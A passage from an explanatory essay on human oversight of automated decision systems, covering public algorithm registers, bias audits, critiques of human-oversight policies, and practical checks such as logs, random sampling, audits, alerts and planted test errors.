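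Later registers have had large gaps. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the national algorithm register. The UK made its transparency standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 published records as of January 2025. Both registers filled slowly but have grown since these counts.

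Outsiders often can't tell whether a missing register entry or audit breaks the rules. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit if they use certain automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law didn't cover their tool because it left humans enough discretion. An applicant who sees only a web form can't tell which.

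The EU database should have an advantage over a voluntary list, because Article 26 bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that they find is missing from it. The public still won't see every entry, because police, migration and border systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers who conclude that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk must also register it, though the 2026 amendments cut the information they have to give.

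Missing entries are much easier to count than the people who consult these registers. Lawyers and campaigners probably use them more than the people affected do. In 2023 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, launched its own register of government algorithms, based partly on freedom of information requests. A night worker who doesn't know that the fall detector exists won't look it up, but a lawyer acting for a resident's family might. Registers therefore mainly help people who already suspect something.

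### Can a human overseer make things worse?

A legal duty to have an overseer could do harm if it makes a bad system acceptable. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the overseer instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

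The strength of this argument depends on what would have happened without the overseer. Suppose that caseworkers wrongly refuse five benefit claims in 100, while an algorithm would wrongly refuse nine. An overseer catches a third of the algorithm's mistakes, which leaves six. The overseer has made the algorithm safer, but if the agency adopted it only because it came with an overseer, claimants are worse off than before.

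Green proposed institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it. San Diego's surveillance ordinance follows a similar principle.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism in their 2026 framework. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an overseer who approves everything would not count as effective. They distinguish three increasingly demanding achievements: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better with the AI than either would alone. They also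 provide a template for recording who oversees what, with which tools and in how much time.

Filling in a template doesn't show that the arrangement works, and an agency could do it as mechanically as it appoints an overseer. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is harder to satisfy with paperwork. But institutions can also give false reassurance, as when Ofqual's advisory group and San Diego's privacy board lacked the power to act on what they found.

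In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that rules and audits aren't enough if people lack the judgement to use them. They propose teaching oversight at every stage of education, because most people meet AI in daily life and not as trained professionals. Their paper is theoretical and offers no data. In the experiments on automation bias, the bias persisted despite training and instructions, which is a reason to doubt that education alone would achieve much.

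Green's argument seems most convincing for systems like the biased health algorithm, where no single decision looked wrong and a doctor's approval added little. It is weaker where the overseer has independent knowledge. A doctor who took part in the consultation can correct a scribe's note, and no longer requiring her to sign it would make patients less safe.

### Giving a hidden system something to inspect

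Designers can leave a system in the ceiling and still give people a way to check it. The simplest way is a log, but someone has to read it. In a field trial that Peter Wouters and John Bos published in 2000, commercial fleets in Belgium and the Netherlands fitted data recorders to some of their vehicles, and accidents fell by about 20%. The drivers knew about the recorders, so the effect probably came from their expecting someone to look at the data. If a fall detector keeps a log, the chance that someone will read it might make the supplier more careful, but it won't change how the detector works.

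The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short to detect some problems. The study that found racial bias in the health algorithm used three years of scores and records. If a hospital had deleted scores after six months, the researchers would have had much less to compare.

Reading everything is rarely practical. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases, or on the kinds of mistake they had learned to expect from the AI.

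Reviewers can find out whether a system has a problem by reading a random sample of its decisions. If 2% of the decisions contain a serious error, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if reviewers recognise only a third of the errors, as the doctors did with faulty draft messages, their chance of finding one falls to about 63%, and they would need a sample of about 450 to get back to 95%.

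Reviewing even a perfect sample corrects few individual decisions. If 200 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a review of 150 will find about three errors. The people affected by the other 197 benefit only if the reviewer traces the cause and someone reopens past cases. Sampling therefore works much better for errors that people can undo later, such as a wrong bill, than for errors such as a missed fall.

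The best trial of audits that I would apply here comes from road building.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken reported a randomised experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Telling villages that they would certainly face a government audit, instead of a 4% chance of one, reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average, even though they could see the work. The result applies more to the suppliers and deployers of AI systems than to the systems themselves, because software can't respond to the threat of an audit the way corrupt officials can.

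Alerts notify people of problems without waiting for a review, but each added alert takes attention from the others. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder in their electronic records with each additional reminder in a visit. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may have involved more complicated patients. Still, a care home that adds a fault alert for every sensor should probably remove some other alerts first.

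Planting known errors can keep reviewers practised at finding rare ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for hidden objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In a 2007 follow-up, short bursts of training with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find more of the rare targets afterwards. Airport security uses a related method, inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. A hospital could do the same with its sample of AI notes, as long as it removed the planted errors before they reached a patient's record.

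When a system is supposed to be quiet most of the time, engineers can also have it signal regularly that it is running, so that silence indicates a fault. Each ceiling sensor could send a message every minute, and the pager would sound if the messages stopped. Staff could then tell a quiet night from a failed sensor. A sensor blocked by a curtain would keep sending messages, so someone would still have to test whether its view of the floor is clear.
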